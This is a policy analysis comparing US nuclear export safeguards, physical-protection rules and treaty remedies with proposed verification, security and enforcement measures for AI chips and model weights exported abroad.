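The IAEA does most of the checking. Its inspectors visit reactors and fuel plants under agreements with each country, and the United States relies heavily on their findings. No comparable body inspects exported AI chips, although BIS, the chip companies and Congress are looking for ways to find out where the chips have gone.

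### Accounts, seals and inspections

A non-nuclear-weapon state signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which requires it to tell the IAEA how much nuclear material it has in all its peaceful activities and where. It must also give the IAEA design information for each plant and set up a national office to account for the material. Inspectors verify the first declaration and then check any later changes.

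The accounting works like stocktaking in a warehouse. For each "material balance area", usually a plant or part of one, the IAEA calculates how much material should be there by adding what has come in to the opening stock and subtracting what has gone out. The operator measures what is there, and inspectors check a sample of the measurements. A plant that begins the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If the operator finds only 109 kg, the missing kilogram is called "material unaccounted for". The cause may be a measuring error, residue in the pipes or diversion, and inspectors have to work out which.

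Power reactors are fairly easy to check because inspectors can count the fuel, which comes in large assemblies with serial numbers. Reprocessing plants are much harder to check because the plutonium is dissolved in liquid. If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, its accounts have a margin of error of 80 kg.

Inspectors therefore use physical checks as well as accounts. They put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and leave cameras running between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) mentions a newer system that adds laser scanners to the cameras, so that anyone moving a guarded item undetected would have to fool both. Inspectors also take swabs, because tiny particles of uranium can reveal that a plant has enriched beyond the level it declared.

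### How much, and how soon

The IAEA plans inspections around "significant quantities". A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. A bomb can be made with less, since the one dropped on Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. The IAEA also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect that this much is missing, based on how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

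| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

For example, a typical fuel assembly for a large reactor might contain 460 kg of uranium enriched to 4 per cent, which includes about 18 kg of uranium-235. Slightly more than four fresh assemblies make up a significant quantity, and inspectors have a year to notice that they are missing, because the country would still have to enrich the uranium further. After a few years in the reactor, each assembly contains 4 to 5 kg of plutonium, so two hold about one significant quantity, and the goal for noticing a loss falls to three months. If a plant separates that plutonium, the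 goal falls to one month.

The 80 kg margin of error at the large reprocessing plant equals ten significant quantities. This is one reason the United States wants both inspections and a veto over reprocessing.

### What inspectors cannot see

Kerr and Nikitin explain that, in practice, a comprehensive agreement limits the IAEA to facilities and activities the government has declared. Routine inspections also cover only places with nuclear material, so they exclude a workshop that makes centrifuges but contains no uranium, even though the centrifuges could end up in a secret enrichment plant. The IAEA may request a special inspection elsewhere, but the government can refuse, as North Korea did in 1993.

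Iraq exposed this weakness. Its government ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while IAEA inspectors were regularly visiting its declared sites. After the IAEA learned the extent of the programme in the early 1990s, its members negotiated the Additional Protocol, which they completed in 1997. According to the Arms Control Association, a country that adopts it must:

- admit inspectors to places that support the nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines;
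- open any building at a nuclear site at short notice;
- report more about its research and its relevant imports;
- allow wider environmental sampling;
- give access to undeclared locations when the IAEA has questions about them.

The protocol still depends on the IAEA having some idea where to look and on the government's continued consent. Iran began applying it under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped in 2021, three years after the United States left the deal.

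By September 2026, 160 countries had signed an Additional Protocol and 146 protocols were in force, according to Kerr and Nikitin. Argentina and Brazil, the two Section 123 partners without a protocol, check each other's nuclear accounts through a joint system, in addition to IAEA safeguards. India has a protocol, but critics consider it much weaker than the model text.

### The Saudi substitute

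The duty to keep American exports under safeguards has no end date, so American agreements commonly plan for the possibility that the IAEA will stop inspecting. If it does, the two governments must arrange equivalent checks between themselves, known as fallback safeguards.

The US-Saudi bilateral safeguards agreement of 2026 gives the IAEA extra rights while ordinary inspections continue, so it is not a fallback of this kind. The Trump administration presents it as an adequate substitute for the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would carry it out, and the agency's Board of Governors must approve it. *U.S.-Saudi Deal Said to Loosen Nonproliferation Vows* (Davenport, 2026) quotes an administration report to Congress that rules out any transfer of nuclear material or equipment under the Section 123 agreement until the safeguards agreement is in force.

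The extra rights apply only at "covered sites". Any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or related research that Saudi Arabia carries out under the Section 123 agreement must take place at one of these sites. Saudi Arabia has 180 days to give the IAEA a list of the sites, a description of each building and a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work, and must update this information every year. Inspectors can enter a covered site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and can take environmental samples. The model Additional Protocol has the same notice periods, so the Saudi agreement comes fairly close to it at these sites.

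The agreement adds very little elsewhere. The Arms Control Association, which has reviewed the text, believes that uranium mining and milling would fall outside the agreement if Saudi Arabia did the work alone. The agreement also does not appear to give the IAEA access to undeclared sites. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question unanswered, the two governments must consult the IAEA about how to resolve it, but the text does not require Saudi Arabia to open another location.

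The administration argues that the agreement gives the IAEA the "necessary tools to verify the absence of diversion" and concentrates on the most sensitive work. It also argues that American involvement would keep rival suppliers from gaining influence over the Saudi programme for decades. Critics reply that a government could not only divert material from a known plant but also build a second plant in secret. The Additional Protocol exists largely to help inspectors find such secret plants.

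The critics are right that the new agreement would not cover a small centrifuge hall elsewhere in Saudi Arabia, even though an American-built enrichment plant would probably be among the most closely watched buildings in the country. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its Non-Proliferation Treaty commitments. However, the government has declined to comment on reports of an undeclared nuclear site near al Uyaynah, and the bilateral agreement does not appear to give inspectors a right to visit it.

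### Counting chips

Exported chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. Each chip is a separate, identifiable object, like a fuel assembly, so inspectors can count chips without measurement error. An inspector could visit a data centre and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with a list.

It is difficult to get an accurate list of the chips in each data centre. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS knows from licences and export filings what companies have shipped, but these records don't show what a data centre holds today. Only foreign buyers that BIS has approved in advance as "Data Center Validated End Users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. In nuclear terms, BIS has a record of receipts but usually no closing stock to compare with it. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, although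 complete coverage would need help from foreign governments and resellers.

Serial numbers are also easy to fake. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the men filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying copied labels, and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who switches on the equipment and verifies a chip's identity cryptographically is harder to fool.

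Physical inspections take many staff, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest two cheaper checks. An auditor could direct a live video tour, giving unexpected instructions so that staff cannot substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed. BIS could also choose chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre.

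Much of this work would fall to companies or private auditors, because BIS has too few staff and outdated technology. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. They would also lack the standing of IAEA inspectors, whose access rests on an agreement with the host government. Avellar and Grunewald think following chips through foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. A bilateral chip agreement could provide that cooperation, which would be one of the stronger practical reasons to sign one.

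### Finding a chip from a distance

Location verification uses the time a message takes to reach a chip and come back. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge. The chip answers using a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 km, the farthest that light could travel and return in that time. It is more likely within 1,000 km, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. Either distance rules out mainland China. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how measurements from several servers can narrow the area further. The method is imprecise, as *Mechanisms to Verify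 International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes, but it often only has to show which country a chip is in. Showing that a data centre near the Chinese border is outside China would require a server very close to it.

A chip's location can be checked without revealing its address to a foreign government. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a suitably secure device could itself measure the delay and report only that it is in a permitted area.

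The cost looks modest. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that the software would cost less than $1 million and that 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also reports the objection that a smuggler could deceive the system with proxies or artificial delays. But added delay makes a chip look further away, which would not help someone make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore. A smuggler might gain more by taking control of a landmark server or, if the system assumes ordinary internet speeds, by using an unusually fast connection.

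The owner could also extract the chip's secret key, ship the chip to China, and leave a decoy in the approved data centre that uses the key to answer the server. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a possible defence that recognises each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead of by a key. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint.

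Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200 chips from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two starting values, for a total of 480 runs. They used eight of every ten runs to register the chip's fingerprint and the other two to test whether they could recognise it. They identified the right chip from a single test run 98.8 per cent of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they identified every chip correctly, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

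The experiment tested which chip was answering, not where it was. It involved only 24 chips, and Tee and Happel say that somebody still needs to check whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature. Timing could be a serious problem because each run took about 2.9 seconds. A variation of 1 per cent would be 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel almost 3,000 km through fibre and back. A smuggler could hide a long move within that variation, or make the program run faster to offset the signal's extra travel time.

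There is less evidence on the timing method itself. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia H100 chips, but they give no accuracy figures. They rate the method's effectiveness as "high", the same as for on-site inspections, but say that all their ratings are judgements, not test results. Nvidia is developing its own version, which would use servers it runs.

### The Chip Security Act

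The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved an amended version in March 2026. Its main clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered exports. The original bill allowed 180 days.

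The mechanism could be a location check or a programme of on-site audits or inventories. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presents this flexibility as protecting data centres that are deliberately kept offline. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows the date can move equipment before the auditors arrive, which is why short notice matters in nuclear inspections. The Commerce Department could presumably require surprise visits, but the wording Rehman quotes does not oblige it to.

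Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026). This duty could help because resellers and maintenance staff may notice a diversion before any inspector does. It would also make BIS depend on companies to report their own customers.

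The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review* and adds that Nvidia never put this in writing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that by the end of November, Nvidia had announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the locations of its chips.

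The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate version of the annual defence bill included it. Lawmakers were still circulating revised wording for the final text in late November, and on 3 December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) described the chip measures as still under consideration.

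### What a location does not show

A registry and audits would do for chips much of what material accounting does for uranium. Location checks would partly fill the role of seals and cameras by providing some information between inspections. But they work only after a chip is installed and connected, so they would miss a diversion from a warehouse. A missing response is also hard to interpret. CSIS notes that large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once and that some data centres have no outside connection.

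None of these measures matches the Additional Protocol's search for undeclared activity. If smugglers take chips to an unknown building and never connect them to a landmark server, a registry may show that the chips are missing but not where they went. Finding them would take intelligence work and cooperation from other governments.

The larger difference is that a chip can do prohibited work without leaving its rack. To make a bomb from reactor fuel, a government has to remove or process the material, and either step can cause discrepancies in the nuclear material accounts or leave physical traces. As CSIS puts it, a chip in Singapore could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor, and a location check would produce the same result for both. Chinese developers were renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce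 Department issued an interim rule on the practice on 16 November 2026.

Checking use therefore requires information about customers and their computing. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing a customer's declared purpose with its known business, but rate the check's effectiveness as low because a front company can invent a plausible purpose. They rate audits of how much computing a cloud provider supplies to each customer somewhat higher. An auditor would calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. A thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 10²⁴ operations if they ran at 40 per cent of that speed for 30 days.

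That figure could reveal a very large training run, but not whether the model was for medicine or weapons design. A customer could also split the work among several providers, so the providers would need to share records to detect it. Avellar and Grunewald's proposal also has no counterpart to the IAEA's 8 kg of plutonium, since it leaves the thresholds for closer checks as "X" chips and "Y" hours of use. Choosing those numbers would be difficult because some of the most dangerous uses, such as work on biological weapons, may not need unusually large amounts of computing.

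## How must nuclear material be guarded, and what would that duty mean for an AI data center abroad?

The country that holds nuclear material is responsible for protecting it from theft and sabotage. This duty, called physical protection, is separate from safeguards, under which inspectors check whether a government has diverted material. A Section 123 agreement requires the partner to provide adequate physical protection, but it gives American officials no right to visit the site and check.

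### What counts as adequate

The export rules define the "adequate physical security" that paragraph (6) of Section 123a requires. Section 127 of the Atomic Energy Act makes adequate security a condition of every significant nuclear export, and a partner meets that condition by providing protection equivalent to what NRC regulations require. In March 1978 Congress gave the NRC 60 days to write those regulations, which had to be at least as strict as any international guidelines to which the United States subscribes.

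The export condition in Section 127 is slightly wider than the agreement's promise under paragraph (6). Both cover nuclear material, but Section 127 also covers the exported reactor or plant, which a saboteur could attack without stealing anything.

The NRC's current rule, in eCFR's *Physical security standards*, requires protection "at least comparable" to the recommendations in the fifth revision (January 2011) of INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's guidance on physical protection. The guidance is voluntary for IAEA members, but a country that wants American reactors or fuel has to meet it.

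Recommendations for fences and guards appear at this level. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit of American nuclear material overseas, summarised the previous revision, which recommended vaults, perimeter barriers, intrusion sensors, alarms, procedures for controlling the material, and trained forces to guard it and respond to an attack. Each government decides how to combine these measures. An IAEA official told the auditors that arrangements could differ as long as they formed an effective system.

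The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty that entered into force in 1987, adds binding duties. At first it dealt mainly with international shipments, for which parties must meet defined standards, according to NTI, a Washington non-profit. Under the NRC's version of the transport rules, escorts must keep the most dangerous shipments under constant surveillance and be able to reach a response force quickly. A 2005 amendment extended the treaty to material in use or storage within a country and required parties to protect nuclear facilities from sabotage. It took effect only in May 2016, after two-thirds of the parties had ratified it.

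The President may suspend nuclear cooperation with a country that has not ratified the Convention, but the law doesn't require this.

### The three categories

INFCIRC/225 sorts material into three categories, and Category I needs the strongest protection. The table gives the thresholds from the NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*. For enriched uranium, the weights refer only to the uranium-235 it contains.

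| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unirradiated plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Fresh uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Fresh uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
| Fresh uranium enriched to less than 10 per cent | None | None | 10 kg or more |
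| Used fuel made from natural or low-enriched uranium | None | Recommended for transport | None |

The typical fuel assembly in the earlier safeguards example, enriched to 4 per cent and holding about 18 kg of uranium-235, is in Category III while fresh. Irradiation in the reactor moves it up to Category II, at least for transport. If a plant then separates the 4 to 5 kg of plutonium inside, that plutonium is in Category I.

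Radiation also protects fuel, because it can kill a thief. Highly enriched fuel may therefore drop one protection category while its unshielded dose rate at one metre is above 1 gray per hour. At that rate, a person standing there would probably receive a fatal dose within several hours. The dose rate falls as the fuel's radioactivity decays, and the fuel eventually returns to its original category.

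Under these thresholds, the required protection rises sharply at 20 per cent enrichment, which is the upper limit that the American and Saudi governments could eventually agree for a Saudi plant using American technology. A store of 30 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent contains 5.9 kg of uranium-235 and falls in Category III. At exactly 20 per cent, the same store would contain 6 kg and fall in Category I, which requires the most heavily guarded kind of building, although the material is almost the same.

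### When the Defense Department must be consulted

Section 133 of the Act, added in 1986, requires a further check on large transfers. Before the NRC licenses an export of more than 2 kg of plutonium, or more than 5 kg of uranium enriched above 20 per cent, the Secretary of Defense must be consulted on whether the protection would deter theft, sabotage and terrorism. The same applies before the Secretary of Energy approves a transfer under an existing agreement. If intelligence indicates a genuine terrorist threat, the Secretary of Defense must send a written assessment that describes the improvements needed.

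Section 133 requires consultation with the Secretary of Defense but does not give the Secretary a veto. Its uranium threshold was 20 kg until Congress lowered it in 1994. The threshold is similar to Category I's but not identical, because the U.S. Code counts all the uranium in the shipment, while Category I counts only the uranium-235. For example, 6 kg of uranium enriched to 25 per cent requires consultation, although its 1.5 kg of uranium-235 puts it only in Category II.

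### Visits by invitation

The NRC judges a partner's security partly on written assurances from its government and partly on visits and other information. It makes one judgement for the whole country, so it could miss a badly guarded site in a country with a good national system.

American teams have been visiting foreign sites since 1974, usually led by the Energy Department. They concentrate on research reactors that use highly enriched uranium. GAO reviewed all 27 agreements then in force and found that most allowed the two governments to review and consult on physical protection, but none gave the United States a specific right to verify it, so the teams can visit only the sites that the partner allows.

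A pending export licence is often the best way for American teams to get access to a foreign site. GAO found two cases in which a partner applied for highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site. This works less well after a country has stopped ordering, even though it may still have material from earlier orders.

The visits vary in quality. Staff at one site described theirs as a "tour" and received no written recommendations. At another site, the team recommended perimeter fences with sensors between them, cameras and vehicle barriers. The auditors later saw an armed guard there, outside the building that held Category I material, and a 12-foot fence under construction. In a third country, the supervisor of a research reactor objected to the team's findings on grounds of national sovereignty.

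### What the auditors found

The GAO audit covered 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. Sites met the IAEA guidelines on 27 visits and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown because the team could not assess the site or the records were missing. The teams gave priority to countries with the most dangerous material, so these figures are not a failure rate for all sites with American material.

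American teams were also slow to follow up, taking at least five years to return in 13 of the 21 cases where a site fell short. Their goal was to visit every country with Category I quantities of American material at least once every five years. GAO estimated that they had met this goal for two countries and missed it for 21. According to the records, they had never visited 12 facilities that had received Category I quantities of American highly enriched uranium.

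Paying for better equipment did not always fix poor security. In 2009 GAO visited five foreign research reactors that had already received American security upgrades and found conditions at four that did not meet the guidelines. At one, staff let visitors into restricted areas without searching them or their bags. Two had never held an exercise with the outside force that was supposed to help the guards in an attack.

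In 1992 Congress asked for an account of all the highly enriched uranium that the United States had exported. Officials had 90 days, and verified the location of 1,160 kg out of an estimated 17,500 kg, or about 7 per cent, which is the best-known figure in the 2011 audit. The other 93 per cent was not necessarily missing, since some partners had not replied in time and some figures disagreed. But officials never finished the work, and in 2011 the Energy Department and the NRC still could not give the auditors a current inventory.

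The United States could not rely on IAEA inspections to track the nuclear material covered by its agreements, because the IAEA does not record which material carries obligations to the United States and keeps countries' data confidential. The United States compared records every year with only five partners, and only one of them gave figures for each facility. Japan's annual report was 69 pages long, while Euratom's, which covered 27 countries, was one page.

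The Energy Department, the State Department and the NRC generally rejected GAO's recommendations. They argued that a full tracking system was impractical and that demands for access could damage sensitive relationships. Section 123 agreements are also reciprocal. If the United States asked Australia for figures on each facility, Australia could ask for the same, and the Energy Department would have to report on hundreds of American sites that hold Australian material.

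The objection about cost is reasonable for low-enriched fuel. It is weaker for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are kept in far fewer places and are what a thief would most want. The Energy Department also argued that nobody had stolen American material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two low-enriched fuel rods disappeared. GAO replied that reported thefts are a poor measure when inventories are incomplete.

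### What changed afterwards

In 2012, the Energy Department adopted a formal method for choosing which sites to visit. It completed a first inventory of American highly enriched uranium overseas in 2013, and by 2017 it had started an inventory of plutonium, which it expected to take several years. According to GAO, as of September 2016 no agency had set up annual reporting of weapons-usable material at each facility.

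The United States did not obtain access rights. In August 2015 the State Department told the auditors that it had not sought them because it did not think partners would agree. Congress did not add them to the Atomic Energy Act either.

GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015) identified 11 important sites that no American team had visited for over 20 years. Together, they held more than 3,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium. GAO now lists its recommendation to visit such sites as implemented, but its explanation describes work that the Energy Department finished in September 2014, a year before the report came out. The explanation therefore doesn't show that anyone has since visited the 11 sites.

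Removing material has gone better. Between April 2009 and December 2013, the Energy Department removed or disposed of over 1,600 kg of highly enriched uranium and plutonium worldwide, exceeding its goal of 1,201 kg. It completed physical upgrades at only 32 of the 43 buildings planned. In 2011, however, about 12,400 kg of the exported uranium was ineligible for return. Most of it was in special reactor fuels in Germany, France and Japan that the United States had no approved way to handle, although American officials considered it well protected.

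### Security levels for model weights

An AI data center contains chips, which a thief has to carry away. It often also stores model weights, the numbers set during a model's training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable hardware and remove restrictions its developer imposed.

The most widely used security scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker its defences would probably stop.

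| Security level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state's cyber agency, in a routine operation | $10 million |
| SL5 | The same kind of agency, in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

For the higher levels, RAND recommends keeping weights on a few closely controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and making it hard to copy the weights out through the software that uses them. It judged that reaching SL5 would require years of further work and help from governments.

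Unlike the nuclear categories, which grade the material and leave each government to assess its own threats, RAND's levels grade the defences. They do not determine which AI models need which level. AI companies have since tried to match protections to models. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for some dangerous capabilities, and to SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, for a model that it thought might help people make biological or chemical weapons.

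Both companies set their own thresholds. Measuring a model's capabilities is also much less settled than weighing plutonium, and researchers may discover a dangerous capability after the weights have gone abroad.

### What the United States asks of foreign data centres

BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme in October 2024. An approved data centre can receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Applicants must describe their physical security, computer access controls, network and customers. They must also give American officials the right to conduct on-site reviews, which GAO could not find in any nuclear agreement.

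The programme has no published scale like Categories I to III. Applicants explain their security, and officials decide whether it is good enough. BIS can therefore adapt the conditions to each site, but outsiders cannot tell whether two data centres with similar chips and models must meet the same standard.

Less is public about the large Gulf sites. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised chip exports to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The announcement did not set these out. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 said a binding agreement, with assurances to both governments, would cover the security of their joint work. In both cases, the public wording is about as specific as "adequate physical security" would be without the detail in the NRC's rule and the IAEA guidance.

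### How far the nuclear model carries over

A physical protection duty for data centres could follow the same chain, with a short promise in a bilateral agreement, a BIS rule that defines it and a technical standard that experts could revise. The table compares the nuclear system with what such a duty might contain.

| | Nuclear material | AI data centre abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | Plutonium, uranium and the plants that hold them | Chips and model weights |
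| Threat | Theft or sabotage, mainly by terrorists or insiders | Theft of chips; copying of weights by hackers, insiders or states |
| Grading | Categories I to III, by type and quantity | RAND's SL1 to SL5, matched to the capability of the models on site |
| Inspector | The host government; American teams by invitation | American officials or approved auditors, with access agreed in advance |
| Remedy | Upgrades, removal of material, refusal of the next licence | Upgrades, removal of weights, suspension of chip deliveries |

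The greatest difference between guarding plutonium and guarding model weights is that a thief can copy weights without removing them. The owner would still have the original and might never notice the theft, whereas an inventory can reveal missing plutonium. Even if the owner did discover the theft, suspending chip deliveries would not recover the copy.

Copying can also be quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Someone could send it out of the building in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the operator limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same transfer would take more than nine days, which gives staff a better chance of noticing. The limit would not stop an employee with access to the storage system from copying the weights to a portable drive. Encryption can help if the employee cannot get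 the keys.

Fences and guards would still protect the chips and make it harder for outsiders to tamper with equipment. They would do little against a remote attack, and even less against a host government that wanted the model weights for itself. Nuclear physical protection relies on the host's own police and guards, while safeguards inspectors check whether the host itself is misusing the material. No equivalent inspection would reliably reveal that a host had secretly copied the weights, so a data center's security would also have to work against the host government.

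For the most capable models, the nuclear policy most worth copying may be to reduce the amount of material that needs guarding. The NRC may license exports of highly enriched uranium for a foreign research reactor only if no suitable lower-enriched fuel exists, the recipient promises to switch when such fuel becomes available, and the United States is actively developing it. A chip agreement could similarly allow a foreign data center to run most models while keeping the weights of the most dangerous ones in the United States. Foreign customers could still use those models over the internet, but a host government that wanted AI services independent of American control would probably object.

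## What happens if a partner breaks the terms?

The United States has four remedies. It can cut off exports under Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, suspend cooperation under the agreement's own clauses, terminate the agreement, or demand its exports back. Only the last remedy affects material and equipment that the partner already has.

| Remedy | Trigger | Who decides | What continues afterwards |
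|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff under Section 129 | Any of seven kinds of conduct listed in the statute | The President, who may also waive the cutoff | The agreement, and the partner's duties for goods it already has |
| Suspension | Breaches listed in the agreement | The government that did not commit the breach | The same |
| Termination | A breach or simple notice, depending on the agreement | Either government, depending on the agreement | Safeguards, by law; other duties if the agreement preserves them |
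| Right of return | A nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards; an agreement may add others | The US government | Duties covering anything not yet returned |

### The cutoff in Section 129

Section 129, as printed in the U.S. Code, has two lists of triggers. Exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state must stop if the President finds that, since 10 March 1978, it has:

- tested a nuclear explosive;
- ended or repudiated its IAEA safeguards;
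- broken a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in a material way;
- carried out work with nuclear material that has "direct significance" for making or acquiring a nuclear explosive, without making enough progress towards stopping.

Exports to any country, including a nuclear-weapon state, must stop if the President finds that it has:

- materially violated its agreement with the United States, or the terms on which it received American goods outside an agreement;
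- helped or encouraged a non-nuclear-weapon state to do such bomb-related work, without making enough progress towards stopping;
- agreed to transfer reprocessing equipment, materials or technology to the control of a non-nuclear-weapon state, outside international arrangements that the United States has joined.

All seven triggers depend on a presidential finding, and Section 129 sets no deadline for making one. The two triggers about bomb-related work also let the President judge whether the country has made "sufficient progress" towards stopping that work. A nuclear test would be hard to ignore, but a President could argue for years about whether a safeguards violation was "material".

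Once the President has made a finding, exports can continue only under a waiver. The President must determine that a cutoff would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardise the common defence and security, and must send Congress the reasons. The waiver takes effect after 60 days of continuous session unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. Until 2008 a concurrent resolution was enough to block a waiver. Now the President can veto the resolution, so Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to block one. A President who wants exports to continue can more easily avoid this process by not making a finding.

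A separate ban, added in 2005, covers countries that the Secretary of State has identified as sponsoring terrorism. Unlike the main cutoff, it also stops technical assistance and dual-use nuclear goods, although it allows some safety and monitoring equipment. To waive it, the President must certify that the waiver will not increase the risk of the country acquiring nuclear weapons or reactors, and one of four further conditions must hold, such as a vital national security interest.

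A country can also be penalised for what its companies do. Kerr and Nikitin describe a 2010 law that bars nuclear export licences for countries whose companies or other entities are under American sanctions for certain weapons-related dealings with Iran. The President can waive the ban or approve individual exports.

### Suspension and termination under the agreement

An agreement can add its own remedies. Article 13 of the 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, reproduced in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), lets either government stop cooperating if the other materially violates the terms on storage, retransfer, enrichment, reprocessing, physical protection, peaceful use or safeguards. Either may also stop cooperating if the other ends or materially violates its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The United States has the same right if the UAE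 detonates a nuclear device.

Before acting on a material violation, a government must consider whether the violation was deliberate. If it was not deliberate and can be corrected, the government must try to give the other side a reasonable time to correct it. This matters because the listed terms include physical protection, and American teams have often found weaknesses in the protection of foreign sites. If a fuel store were poorly guarded, the governments would normally discuss repairs before they discussed ending the agreement.

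The same breaches allow termination on 90 days' written notice. Other agreements allow termination without a breach, and China's 2015 agreement lets either government leave on a year's notice.

A partner remains bound by its main promises after termination. Paragraph (1) of Section 123a requires safeguards on American exports to continue after an agreement has ended. The UAE agreement preserves much more, including the American consent rights, the ban on military use, the right of return and the UAE's promise not to enrich or reprocess. These terms last as long as covered material or equipment remains under UAE control, unless both governments agree that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. The American promise to help the UAE obtain a reliable supply of fuel does not survive termination, so the United States could end that commitment while most of the UAE's continued.

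Awkwardly, a cutoff ends the partner's duty under paragraph (2) to accept inspections across its whole nuclear programme. A partner that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must still accept them under that treaty.

### Demanding the exports back

The UAE accepted many more triggers for the right of return than the two in paragraph (4).

| Event or term | Minimum in paragraph (4) | UAE agreement |
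|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test | Right of return | Right of return |
| Terminating or abrogating an IAEA safeguards agreement | Right of return | Right of return |
| Materially violating such an agreement without ending it | No right | Right of return |
| Enriching or reprocessing at home | No right | Right of return |
| Materially violating the terms on retransfer, security or peaceful use | No right | Right of return |
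| Compensation | Not mentioned | Fair market value, paid after removal |

The United States could recall its exports if the UAE began enriching or reprocessing, a trigger the Arms Control Association described as unique among Section 123 agreements. Critics replied that the UAE agreement did not bind other suppliers, such as France. The UAE might therefore still be able to buy elsewhere after a recall.

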